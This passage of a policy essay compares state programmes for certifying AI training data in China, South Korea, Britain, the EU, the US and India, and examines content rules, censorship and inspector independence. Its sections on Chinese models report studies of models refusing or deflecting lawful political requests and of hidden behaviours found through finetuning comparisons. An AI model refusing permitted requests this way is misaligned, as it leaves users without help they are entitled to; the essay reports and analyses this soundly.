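Under the format document, every item should carry an identifier, a version, a source, its terms of use, and a flag showing whether it was machine-generated. An inspector could use these fields to trace a faulty item to its supplier, which Amazon could not do for the abuse images it found.

Evaluators then assess 17 indicators:

| Group | What evaluators assess |
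|---|---|
| Documentation | Basic information, description of the contents, record of how the dataset was built, instructions for use |
| Data quality | Format, security, labelling rules, complete structure, authenticity, consistent content, consistent types, cleanliness |
| Use in models | Diversity, size, timeliness, accurate labels, suitability for the intended model |

Security here includes the absence of content that violates "socialist core values", and the official definition of quality includes a "correct" viewpoint.

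After scoring the dataset, evaluators test it on a benchmark model, because a high-quality dataset is defined as one that is usable for training and effectively improves a model's performance. South Korea's A, B and C grades do not involve such a test. The test is a sensible addition, but its result depends on the model. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions about power stations correctly, and 75 after training on a dataset. Two years later, a better model answers 85 without the dataset and 86 with it, so the same data adds one correct answer instead of 15. An evaluation report would need to name the model, the questions and the date, and even then it would provide little evidence about whether the trained model was safe.

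SAC/TC609 reports that it has evaluated datasets from several organisations, including the state-owned companies China Communications Construction Group, Sinopec and CHN Energy, but its account includes no scores. Most of the 120,000 datasets have probably never had such an evaluation. If each evaluation took a team one week, 100 teams would need about 23 years to evaluate them all.

The draft plan calls for standard evaluation methods and tools and for "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition", so that a dataset assessed in Xiamen would not need another assessment in Beijing. Such an evaluation would be close to a national certificate. In July 2026 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, promised to speed up national standards for format, evaluation and labelling, according to National Business Daily's *国家数据局局长刘烈宏* (2026). But he thought it too expensive to make every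 organisation store its data in the same way, and preferred to attach machine-readable descriptions of what the data means.

Evaluation was still one of the agency's four main steps when it met local officials in Xiamen in November. The meeting concluded that model companies now ask whether they have the right data, whether it is good enough and whether there is enough of it for their needs, rather than whether data exists, according to People's Daily (November 2026).

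### Who can use the Chinese data

Most of this data is not free to download. A national platform began a trial in April 2026. It lists datasets from around the country, but the holders keep the data. Suppliers can list their data on it and have the data evaluated, and developers can search the catalogue. The government wants holders to sell much of the data through state-supervised exchanges, though the draft plan also encourages public-interest bodies to give some away. Hoffman points out that the exchanges log transactions and must hand over data to the security services on request, and she sees the programme as serving political control as well as economic growth.

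A separate standard covers whether a delivered dataset matches the buyer's contract. It was issued by a trade body, the China Chamber of Commerce for Electronics, not the state. Wuming AI's *How China's New AI Training Data Standard Bridges Data Delivery and Model Performance* describes three stages of acceptance. The buyer checks that the files have arrived in working order, then measures the quality of the data, and finally trains a model on it as a trial. This order saves money because a dataset with broken files never reaches the expensive trial.

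Before delivery, the two sides agree on the thresholds, the conditions of the trial and any measures they will waive, so two buyers can accept the same dataset under quite different terms. Negotiated terms suit a contract, since the buyer bears the loss if the thresholds are too low, but they would not suit a public certificate, whose readers had no part in setting them.

State-backed institutes have also released general Chinese text for language models, and there is some public evidence of its effect. In 2024 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a filtered collection of about 500 gigabytes of Chinese web text, which anyone can download. Its researchers trained models with 500 million parameters on 100 billion tokens from this and other collections. The model trained on the filtered text did better overall on ten tests than models trained on the unfiltered version or on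 two other Chinese datasets. This comparison is appropriate, but the same institute made the dataset and ran the test. The models were also small, and Mohri and colleagues found that a filter that helps small models can limit the performance of large ones.

### South Korea's AI Hub

South Korea pays companies to build training data and publishes much of it on AI Hub, a website run by the National Information Society Agency. Builders start by writing a plan, and AI Hub's *인공지능 학습용 데이터셋 구축 안내서* explains what to include for text, speech, scanned documents and video.

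Dataset builders check their own work, and TTA, the standards body that also certifies data, has long tested datasets for the agency. The quality guidelines for these projects cover the variety of the data, the format and accuracy of the labels, and whether a model trained on the data reaches a target score. AI Hub's check is therefore more like the Chinese evaluation than the Korean certificate, which covers only the data and how its holder manages it.

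The government let model developers decide what to build for the 29 datasets released in August 2026. Five teams in a state-funded contest to create Korean foundation models each planned data to fit its own strategy. According to Shin & Kim, the government budgeted 15 billion won for this data in 2025, and the datasets contain about 35 million items. They went through quality checks before being released to other companies.

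This arrangement should produce data that somebody wants, because the teams needed it for their own models. But a team has little reason to pay for data that it already has and only its competitors lack. The government has a separate programme for data that all the teams can share. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 프로젝트 공동활용 데이터 지원사업(2차) 공고* (2026) invited bids for the programme's second round on August 12.

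The teams' models do not show how much the state's data helped, because each team also used other data and its own training methods. To find out, a team would have to train the same model again without the state's data.

### Is the Korean certificate the closest case?

South Korea's data quality certificate has a legal basis, published criteria, and separate, state-approved examiners. When the scheme began in 2023, the science ministry planned to choose examiners by reviewing their documents, visiting their premises and having an advisory group assess their presentations, according to Asia Business Daily.

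The Korean scheme is the closest existing case of a state-backed dataset certificate, because no other programme described here has all of these features. China has criteria and evaluation reports, but nationwide recognition was still a goal in the April draft. Holders of European health data apply their own quality label. Britain asks departments to assess themselves.

The certificate is an odd precedent for AI, though, because the examiners do not test whether the data is useful for training. AI Hub's check includes such a test, but it leads to publication on a website, not a grade that a company could show a customer. A government that wanted to certify training data could combine the two. It would still have to add a measure of representativeness to the certificate's six indicators, and the combined check would show whether the data helps a model do a task, but not whether the model is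 safe.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK government has chosen to issue guidance, *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026). It explains that officials collected most public data to run services or write reports, and often documented it badly. Opening such data does not make it fit for AI. The guidelines ask departments to use efficient formats, keep data accurate and well described, make responsibility for it clear within the organisation, and ensure that it is used lawfully and ethically.

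Governments often publish totals and averages, which are generally unsuitable for training, according to the guidelines. Suppose two clinics each report an average wait of ten days. At one, everybody waits ten days, while at the other, half the patients wait one day and half wait 19. A model trained on the averages cannot learn that some patients wait 19 days, or which ones.

The detailed records would solve this, but they describe identifiable people. Officials can remove names and addresses, but one government AI team found that removing personal information risked making the data less useful. In another project, a team needed more than a year to align several departments' privacy notices before it could begin to analyse responses to public consultations.

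Unlike a scheme that grades completeness, the guidelines also allow gaps in a dataset as long as the data it contains is correct. This is reasonable for many models, but a gap can matter a great deal if the missing records all come from one group. For this reason, under the guidelines, departments should publish known biases and limits on representativeness. Some health service datasets already carry such notes.

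Nobody outside the department has to check any of this. The guidelines list questions for the team that wants to use the data: what task it is for, who approved that use, whether the law allows training on it, and whether its known faults are on record. The guidelines suggest that departments could score datasets on a four-point scale, but reject a single checklist for every dataset and use. This is a fair argument against a general certificate, but a weaker one against certifying a dataset for one stated purpose.

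Interviews for the guidelines also found that the people responsible for data often lack the authority to enforce standards or pay for improvements. The health service has more than 50 systems for managing contacts with patients and others, and 190 services that control who may log in. If a certifier failed a dataset from such a system, the official responsible for it might be unable to fix it.

The guidelines will matter more if Britain builds its planned National Data Library, which is meant to make public data easier for researchers and companies to find and use. A 2025 government action plan on AI recommended that the library start with at least five valuable public datasets. Some could be open to everyone, while others would need controlled access.

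The European Commission's Data Union Strategy of November 2025 puts more emphasis on helping companies with data they already have. It proposes data labs that would link Europe's shared "data spaces" for particular industries to its AI Factories, centres where firms can use public supercomputers. Lab staff can help companies pool, clean and label their data, or remove personal details from it. A small manufacturer with too few photographs of faulty parts to train a model could combine them with other manufacturers' photographs. The participants choose the data and set the terms on which others may use it. Using a lab does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

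### The United States and India

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked a committee of federal agencies to recommend minimum quality standards for scientific data used to train AI, including data from biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Scientific data is a good place to start because researchers can often check a measurement by repeating it. Setting only a minimum also avoids having to decide which of two good datasets is better. But the plan did not create a certificate or specify who would check that a dataset met the standards.

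In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a platform for AI research, called the Genesis Mission, using federal scientific data and supercomputers. The department had 120 days to identify a first set of data and models and to address their format, documentation and provenance. It also had to plan how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and approved companies, with security measures matched to the risk. The order therefore gives the department a reason to adopt standards, at least for its own platform.

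India's government opened AIKosh, a website for sharing datasets and models, in March 2025. Government departments and other contributors supply the data, and users may need permission for some of it. The site scores datasets for "AI readiness". The score can help developers choose among datasets, but it is not an examiner's confirmation that the contents are accurate.

| Programme | Who selects the data | Quality check | Who may use it | Known effect on models |
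|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's high-quality datasets | The state picks the fields; data holders and developers pick the data | 17 indicators and a test on a model, for some datasets | Varies: open, for sale or restricted | No scores in SAC/TC609's account |
| South Korea's AI Hub | Agencies and state-funded model teams | Builder's own checks and outside testing | Mainly Korean users | Testers can check models against a target; effect on the national models unknown |
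| EU data labs | Participating companies and public bodies | Help with cleaning and labelling | Depends on the participants' terms | None known |
| UK government data | Departments | Self-assessment | Varies from open to tightly restricted | None known |
| US scientific data | Federal agencies and their partners | Minimum standards proposed in 2025 | Varies with sensitivity | None known |
| India's AIKosh | Departments and other contributors | Readiness score | Registered users, sometimes with permission | None known |

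The last column of the table shows the weakest part of all these programmes. Governments report the number and size of the datasets they have opened, which are easy to measure. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the data, as the Beijing academy's researchers did when they compared collections. Testing fine-tuning data this way would cost much less than testing pre-training data, and a government that spends billions of won on a collection could afford some of these tests.

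### When the supplier is also the certifier

South Korea's science ministry pays for training data and also approves the bodies that certify data. It issued the certification guidelines jointly with the Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency, according to MLex. The August 2026 call for new datasets carries the names of the heads of the ministry, the promotion agency and the agency that runs AI Hub.

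Suppose a company submits a state-funded dataset for certification, and the approved certifier finds that 8% of the labels are wrong. Failing the dataset would be correct, but it would embarrass the ministry that decides whether the certifier keeps its approval. The certifier might choose an easier sample or give the builder another chance without being asked, and outsiders might never notice.

In China the roles overlap even more. The China Electronics Standardization Institute runs the secretariat of the standards committee. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, this institute and the one that runs the national platform both helped write the 2025 guidelines on building high-quality datasets. The committee has evaluated the datasets of state-owned companies under its own documents. The National Data Administration oversees the committee and also publishes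 the number of datasets as a measure of progress.

Financial incentives add to the pressure for favorable evaluations. In its draft, the National Data Administration encourages companies to use datasets as security for loans, exchange them for shares and turn them into financial products. A favorable evaluation could raise the value of a company's assets, and an unfavorable one could concern its lenders. Local governments that want a successful data industry would also prefer favorable evaluations.

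Defenders of state programmes can reply that anyone may inspect a public dataset, so outsiders would soon expose a false certificate. The case of LAION-5B gives this some support. Thiel found abuse images in it without needing its creators' permission, because the dataset was public. With a closed dataset, outsiders would have had to rely on the developer or a certifier.

But LAION-5B had been public for about 21 months before he published his findings, and anyone could have searched it for known abuse images. Public datasets get inspected only if somebody has the skill, the time and a reason to look. The teams that Mbodji and colleagues interviewed often found faults in public datasets and told nobody. A government could publish a list of reported faults for each dataset and pay people to look for more.

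Some faults also can't be detected from the published file alone. An outsider can find duplicate rows and impossible dates in a table of property taxes, but would need the original valuation or a visit to the house to find out that it is in the wrong tax band. The government usually holds the valuation.

The reply also does not apply to non-public data. AI Hub has generally limited downloads to Korean nationals. South Korea's Data Industry Act, as Shin & Kim explained when it passed, provides for secure zones where people can analyse unreleased data. China rates industry-specific data as highly sensitive, and privacy law often protects the detailed British records that are best for training. A certificate would be most useful for these restricted datasets because few outsiders can check them, but that would also make a biased certificate hardest to detect.

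In South Korea, another part of the state has done some of this checking. The Board of Audit and Inspection found duplication and gaps in quality in a programme that already had guidelines, builders' checks and outside testing. It could criticise the ministries' projects without condemning its own work because it does not build training data or approve certifiers.

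## Content rules set by states and their effect on models

A government can choose what goes into a dataset it pays for. It can also influence data that other people collect by setting content norms, which are rules about the statements, views or images that training data may contain. If a certificate states that a dataset contains none of the material on a list, the political risk depends mainly on whether the list covers crimes, errors or opinions.

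### Illegality, accuracy and viewpoint

| Kind of rule | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on material that is illegal to hold | Images of child sexual abuse | A bomb-making manual, which a person in Britain may keep only with a reasonable excuse |
| Requirement of factual accuracy | A medical text that gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 40 grams instead of 4 | A claim about how the COVID-19 pandemic began |
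| Restriction on viewpoint | A ban on text that harms the nation's image | A ban on discriminatory text, applied to a sermon that only men should be priests |

The manual's legality depends on who has it and why, so a certifier would have to decide whether training a model is a good enough reason to have it. Nobody has proved how the pandemic began, so under an accuracy rule the certifier would have to either choose one theory or keep them all. The sermon expresses a belief that some churches teach and many people consider discriminatory, and fact-checking can't settle whether it should stay in the dataset.

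Viewpoint rules can also conflict with accuracy. A true report of a famine, for example, could violate a rule against harming the national image.

### China's 31 risks

China's standard for chatbot services, GB/T 45654, combines all three kinds of rule in Appendix A, a list of 31 risks in five groups. CSET has translated the list in full.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Main kind of rule |
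|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, obscenity, harmful falsehoods | All three |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health | Viewpoint |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets | Legality |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Breach of privacy, defamation | Legality |
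| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross errors, unhelpful answers | Accuracy |

Even the accuracy rule depends partly on opinion, because it covers answers that seriously conflict with "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception", and a true statement can conflict with what most people think. The first group also includes any other content that laws or regulations prohibit, so it grows whenever the government bans more content.

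CSET (2025) notes that some of these rules address concerns common internationally, such as copyright and personal data, while the guidance on questions about China's political system and history is specific to its censored internet. But inspectors combine everything in one pass rate, so if a dataset fails, outsiders cannot tell from the figure whether the inspectors found pornography, pirated books or reports of protests.

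Companies must put the most effort into the political risks. Their list of banned keywords needs at least 200 entries for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other groups. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide for the newsletter ChinaTalk, concludes that the standard's priority is political censorship. An earlier text also told companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or help make biological weapons, but a May 2024 draft dropped this. The standard's list of risks includes harm to the national image but not biological weapons, unless an inspector counts them under terrorism or another law.

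### What a model must refuse and what it must answer

Companies also test whether a model refuses the right questions. They write at least 500 questions that it should refuse, with 20 or more for each political and discrimination risk. They write another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, gender, age, occupation, health, and "heroic martyrs" (people honoured for dying for the nation). A request for help to overthrow the government would belong in the first set, and a question about what the National People's Congress does in the second.

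A model therefore usually has to answer questions about the Communist Party's history. Its answers must also be free of the listed risks, which include harming the national image, so the official account is the safest one to give.

Specialised products get an exception. For example, the maker of a tax advice chatbot can leave questions about history out of the set the model must answer, but should then include them in the set it must refuse.

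Companies update their test questions every month. According to Bit Wise, they submit the questions to the authorities, who also run their own tests before a service can launch. The standard requires 2,000 questions for the main test, but the technology company NetEase advises its clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 because provincial regulators often demand more than the standard requires. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the compulsory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

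### A ban on blocked information that disappeared

The 2024 text from National Technical Committee 260 barred companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* calls that text stricter about the legality of sources than the draft before it. The training data requirements in the 2025 standard do not include this ban.

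This could let companies use harmless material from blocked websites. If China blocked a foreign newspaper that also publishes good articles about physics, a company could not use those articles under the 2024 text. Under the 2025 text, it would sample the newspaper like any other source and could collect from it if no more than 5% of the content had a listed fault.

The change is probably smaller than it looks, because much of what China blocks would fail under the 31 risks anyway, and the blocking laws still apply. The 2025 standard also dropped an instruction to guide models towards "positive" content. It changed the list of risks from a normative appendix to one for reference, but the political items in the list stayed almost the same.

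### Refusals by Chinese models

Chinese models refuse more political questions than others. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

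When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

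Pan and Xu looked for signs that the training data caused the refusals. Chinese text has been censored for decades, so if gaps in it were the cause, models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The two countries' models also had much closer refusal rates on 30 less sensitive subjects.

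This evidence is useful, but it does not rule out the training data as a cause. If a company had removed a subject from its data in both languages, its model would do badly on that subject in both. The answer about Liu Xiaobo could come from a model that had learned to avoid him or from one that had read almost nothing about him. Pan and Xu also caution that their comparison does not prove regulation caused the difference. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, but it also had academic origins, which could also explain its lower refusal rate.

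In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared each model's responses to different versions of the same request. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, for a total of 216 prompts.

| Developer's country | Refusals when set in China | In a foreign democracy | In a fictional place |
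|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of the same requests about another country, a gap that general caution cannot explain. Chinese regulation cannot fully explain it, because American models were also more reluctant when the requests were about China.

The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise than requests to express opinions. They refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government, but only 42% of requests to express criticism of it. In Chinese, they often avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by referring the user to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of the total in Chinese and 2% in English, so an auditor who counts only refusals would miss many of them.

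Missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused the refusals. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed advice on a petition in Canada but not on the same petition in China. When asked to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the Chinese models correctly classified 95% of the plain criticism as involving no organising. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the refusals came from the training data, later tuning or both.

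Two other pieces of evidence point to later tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares versions of the Chinese model Qwen from before and after post-training. After the researchers adjusted the earlier version to process ordinary text like the later one, the two still differed sharply on sensitive Chinese subjects. The same procedure revealed no such difference in Meta's Llama 2. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which other models trained on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 picked up its censorship, so the censorship is not only a filter on the company's website.

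If post-training causes most refusals, an inspector could certify the pre-training data and learn little about why a model refuses. The refusals might be written out in the fine-tuning examples, if the inspector has access to them.

### State media in training data

Pre-training data seems to matter more for how favourably a model describes a government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for Chinese state propaganda. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with news articles that the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

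Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a certifier who excluded those sites would leave 88% of the matches in the data. Software might find more of them. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that recognises sanitised Chinese text with 91% accuracy, but at that accuracy it would misclassify about 17 million documents in CulturaX.

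Waight and colleagues then tested whether training on such text changes a model's answers. They used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese text, and further pre-trained separate copies on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same kind of post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a copy's answers to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

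This is the best evidence that pre-training data alone can change how a model describes a government, because the researchers changed the data and kept the later training the same. But they used one fairly small model in the main experiment and added the articles at the end of its pre-training, where they may influence the model more than they would if scattered among trillions of tokens.

The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mainly within their borders, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to be more favourable to governments with less press freedom when asked in the local language. Later tuning could also differ between languages, so these comparisons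 cannot isolate the effect of pre-training.

China influenced these American models without certifying anything, by publishing a great deal of free text that developers collected. A certificate that reported how much state-scripted text a dataset contained could help developers resist such influence, but only if the government issuing it was willing to report its own propaganda.

Opinions in ordinary web text may have a similar effect. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify samples from six open training datasets. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all six, by 1.7 to 2.5 times in pre-training data and by 4.5 to 6.3 times in post-training data. On eight policy issues, models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of the documents they were trained on.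 The correlation was already strong in most models before post-training.

However, the four pre-training datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model trained on only one of them would probably match another almost as well. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the models' positions.

### Rules in the United States and Europe

Democracies also have rules about model outputs. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on large language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking", which means that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It also requires "ideological neutrality", which means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

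*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include both principles, and an agency can end a contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. Suppliers must provide an acceptable use policy, materials for users, a way to report bad answers, and summaries of the model, system or data. Agencies can ask for more, including tests with pairs of prompts on political subjects. A tester might ask for a speech in favour of a Democratic tax plan and another in favour of a Republican one, then compare their length and enthusiasm.

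These rules apply to models and set no criteria for what a dataset may contain. Agencies may ask what a developer did in pre-training and post-training that affects factual accuracy, and whether it changed the model to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical details where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance in Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

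The order is much narrower than China's system, because companies can still sell models that don't meet it to buyers other than the federal government. But its idea of neutrality includes a viewpoint. It names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it aims to keep out, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. Another president could name different ideas, and companies that prefer to maintain a single model might then adjust it for all their customers each time the order changes.

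European law relies more on existing definitions of illegality. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on reports of illegal content and leaves other EU and national laws to define what is illegal. It concerns content hosted on platforms and does not cover developers' training data. Article 10 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits.

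That duty differs from the Chinese rule on discrimination. EU law prohibits employers from rejecting applicants because of their ethnicity, but it doesn't prohibit libraries from holding racist novels. A European developer could train on such a novel and comply if the finished system treats people fairly, whereas a Chinese inspector could count the novel's presence in the training data as a fault.

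Laws on content also vary within Europe. Germany and France punish public denial of the Holocaust, and in 2021 Hungary's parliament restricted minors' access to material that "promotes" homosexuality. If a European certifier excluded everything that any member state prohibits, one country's parliament could decide what developers in all 27 leave out of their training data.

### The case that certification is a political lever

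Critics of certification can argue as follows:

1. Developers will need the certificate because governments will require it for licences, subsidies or contracts.
2. A government will write or approve the list of what certified data may not contain.
3. Adding or removing data changes what models say.
4. Users will seldom notice the change.
5. Some government will eventually use the list against opinions it dislikes.

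Certification would then give governments a lever over what models say.

Governments can make the certificate voluntary, but it can still become necessary if large public buyers require it. Governments can also limit it to provenance, which leaves no list of forbidden content to misuse. If a certificate does include such a list, critics have a strong point about who controls it.

The evidence that data changes what models say is weaker. The Llama experiment supports this claim, but later tuning can reverse some effects of pre-training, and most political refusals seem to come from later tuning. A government that wanted to control answers could test the answers, as China does. Alibaba has asked for looser control of training data with more restrictions on output, according to Bit Wise. Controlling data would still help a censor, because a model that wasn't trained on any text about an event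 can't easily describe it, even after somebody removes the model's refusals.

Users are less likely to notice that a model has left something out than that it has refused to answer. China's regulator has already used its influence over training data. In its report on a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for collecting web pages.

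Companies may also remove more than a government asks. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, 10,000 of them forbidden. A strict filter catches 95% of the forbidden documents and wrongly removes 10% of the others. Only 500 forbidden documents remain, so the dataset passes easily, but it has lost 99,000 permitted ones. If inspectors penalise only what companies leave in, nobody has a reason to count that loss. Liu and colleagues suggest such caution as one possible reason Chinese models refuse so much plain criticism. A certifier could reduce the problem by also limiting how much permitted material a filter may remove, much as China limits refusals of questions that a model should answer.

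### Would safeguards be enough?

Supporters of certification can point out that companies already impose political norms without a vote. xAI acknowledged that a software change had steered its chatbot Grok towards a particular political topic. Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after users publicised historically inaccurate ones. An elected government is at least accountable to voters. But customers who disliked Grok could use another chatbot, whereas a compulsory certificate would apply the same norms to every chatbot. The choice is narrower than it seems, since the datasets that Ceron and colleagues examined lean the same way. This shared lean is a good reason to make companies disclose their norms, but not to replace those norms with a government's.

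A certificate could instead exclude only illegal material. This works well for child abuse images, but China also outlaws inciting subversion, an offence that can cover peaceful criticism. A narrower rule would exclude only material that is illegal to possess, not material that is only illegal to publish. A certifier would then have no grounds to reject a document that a public library may lawfully keep. A government could still expand the list, but only by making possession a crime for everyone, which would attract more attention than changing a technical standard. CSET notes that China's standards body has often waited months to publish the full text of new AI safety standards.

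An independent certifier could stop officials from quietly failing a dataset because they disliked its politics. It would not help if the official list of banned content included political criticism, because an honest inspector would still apply the list. To prevent that, the certifier would need either the power to write its own criteria, or a law against criteria based on opinions and courts willing to enforce it.

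Even independent inspectors would struggle to apply a rule requiring political balance. Ceron and colleagues had two people judge the positions that 200 documents took on eight issues. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on financial policy. Neither person worked for a government, yet one could pass a dataset that the other would fail.

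## Who would issue the certificate, how it would be enforced, and whether it is worth having

An inspector's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss the inspector, and on who bears the consequences of a wrong verdict. Governments have little experience inspecting training data. They have more experience with medical devices, food labels and laws that only require developers to describe their data.

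### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a company sells 200,000 labelled photographs of skin, a fifth of them showing dark skin, for training models to detect cancer. The company wants a certificate that the labels are accurate and that the patients are representative of the country's population.

The government or a standards body first writes the criteria, such as the lowest acceptable share of correct labels. A company then applies to a certifier that a ministry or an accreditation body has approved. The approval should cover only one field, because a firm that is good at finding errors in bank records may have no staff who can recognise a melanoma.

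The certifier draws 1,000 photographs at random, and a dermatologist compares each label with the patient's laboratory result. At three minutes per photograph and €150 an hour, this takes 50 hours and costs the company €7,500. If the data passes, the certifier signs a fingerprint of that version and publishes the verdict with the intended use and an expiry date. If it fails, the company needs a way to appeal, and the certifier needs to limit repeat applications, because a poor dataset with a 20% chance of passing by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

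Six months later, the company adds 50,000 photographs, all correctly labelled and all of light skin. This lowers the share of photographs showing dark skin in the whole set from 20% to 16%. Checking the new labels would not reveal the change, so the certifier has to reassess whether the set is representative. If the company released a new version every month, repeating the dermatologist's check each time would cost €90,000 a year.

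A hospital then discovers that its laboratory had mixed up the results for 10,000 of the original photographs. The certifier followed the procedure, since the labels matched the laboratory's records, but the certificate is wrong. Withdrawing it warns new buyers but does not change the models that earlier buyers have already trained. The certifier would need a list of those buyers, and a law or contract would have to specify who pays them to retrain. If the certifier never has to pay, it loses only some of its reputation when it gives a wrong verdict.

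The EU AI Act settles several of these points for high-risk AI systems that outside assessors certify. A certificate lasts at most four years for uses listed in the Act and five for regulated products, and companies can appeal against a decision. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements and the company does not correct the fault in time, the assessor must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. If a system fails assessment because of its training data, the company must retrain it before applying again. These rules work because the company that holds the certificate also controls the model, whereas a company that only sells data cannot make its customers retrain their models.

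### Four kinds of inspector

| Inspector | Who usually pays | Who oversees the inspector | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company | A regulator, if it looks | Most listed high-risk uses under the EU AI Act |
| Private certifier | The company | An accreditation body | SGS's certificate for AI Clearing |
| EU notified body | The company | A national authority | Many medical devices |
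| State agency | Taxpayers, applicants or both | Ministers, courts and state auditors | The FDA's review of medical devices |

Self-assessment is the cheapest option, keeps the data secret and uses the people who know the data best. Outsiders also learn the least from it, because a company that cut corners on its data may well do the same when assessing it. The EU still relies on it heavily. For example, the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants will assess its own system, and no outside body has to confirm the result.

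Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has approved to assess products under EU law. Under the AI Act, they will assess some biometric systems, such as face recognition, although makers that fully apply harmonised standards can assess their own systems instead. Notified bodies can obtain full access to the training data where they need it. They have no record of assessing these systems under the Act yet, because the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

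Private certifiers and notified bodies share a weakness because the companies they inspect are also their customers. Economists led by Esther Duflo studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

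A government could organise data inspection in the same way. Private experts would do the work, and an agency would assign them, pay them and repeat some of their checks. This would avoid most of the commercial pressure without requiring the agency to employ a specialist in every field. Political pressure would remain, particularly if the agency's own ministry had paid for the data.

### Certifying the process

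Companies can already have their data quality management privately certified to ISO/IEC 5259-3. A broader European standard, EN 18286, covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems. *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, says the standard covers governance, control over a system's life cycle and documentation. The standard supports compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act, whose requirements for makers of high-risk systems include documenting how they collect and process data. EVS calls it the first harmonised standard for the Act, though that status has legal effect only after the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

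Neither standard sets a pass mark for a dataset. They are most clearly useful when something goes wrong, because a company with good records could quickly find all 10,000 photographs from the careless laboratory and tell every buyer which ones to remove. Without those records, it might have to withdraw the whole set.

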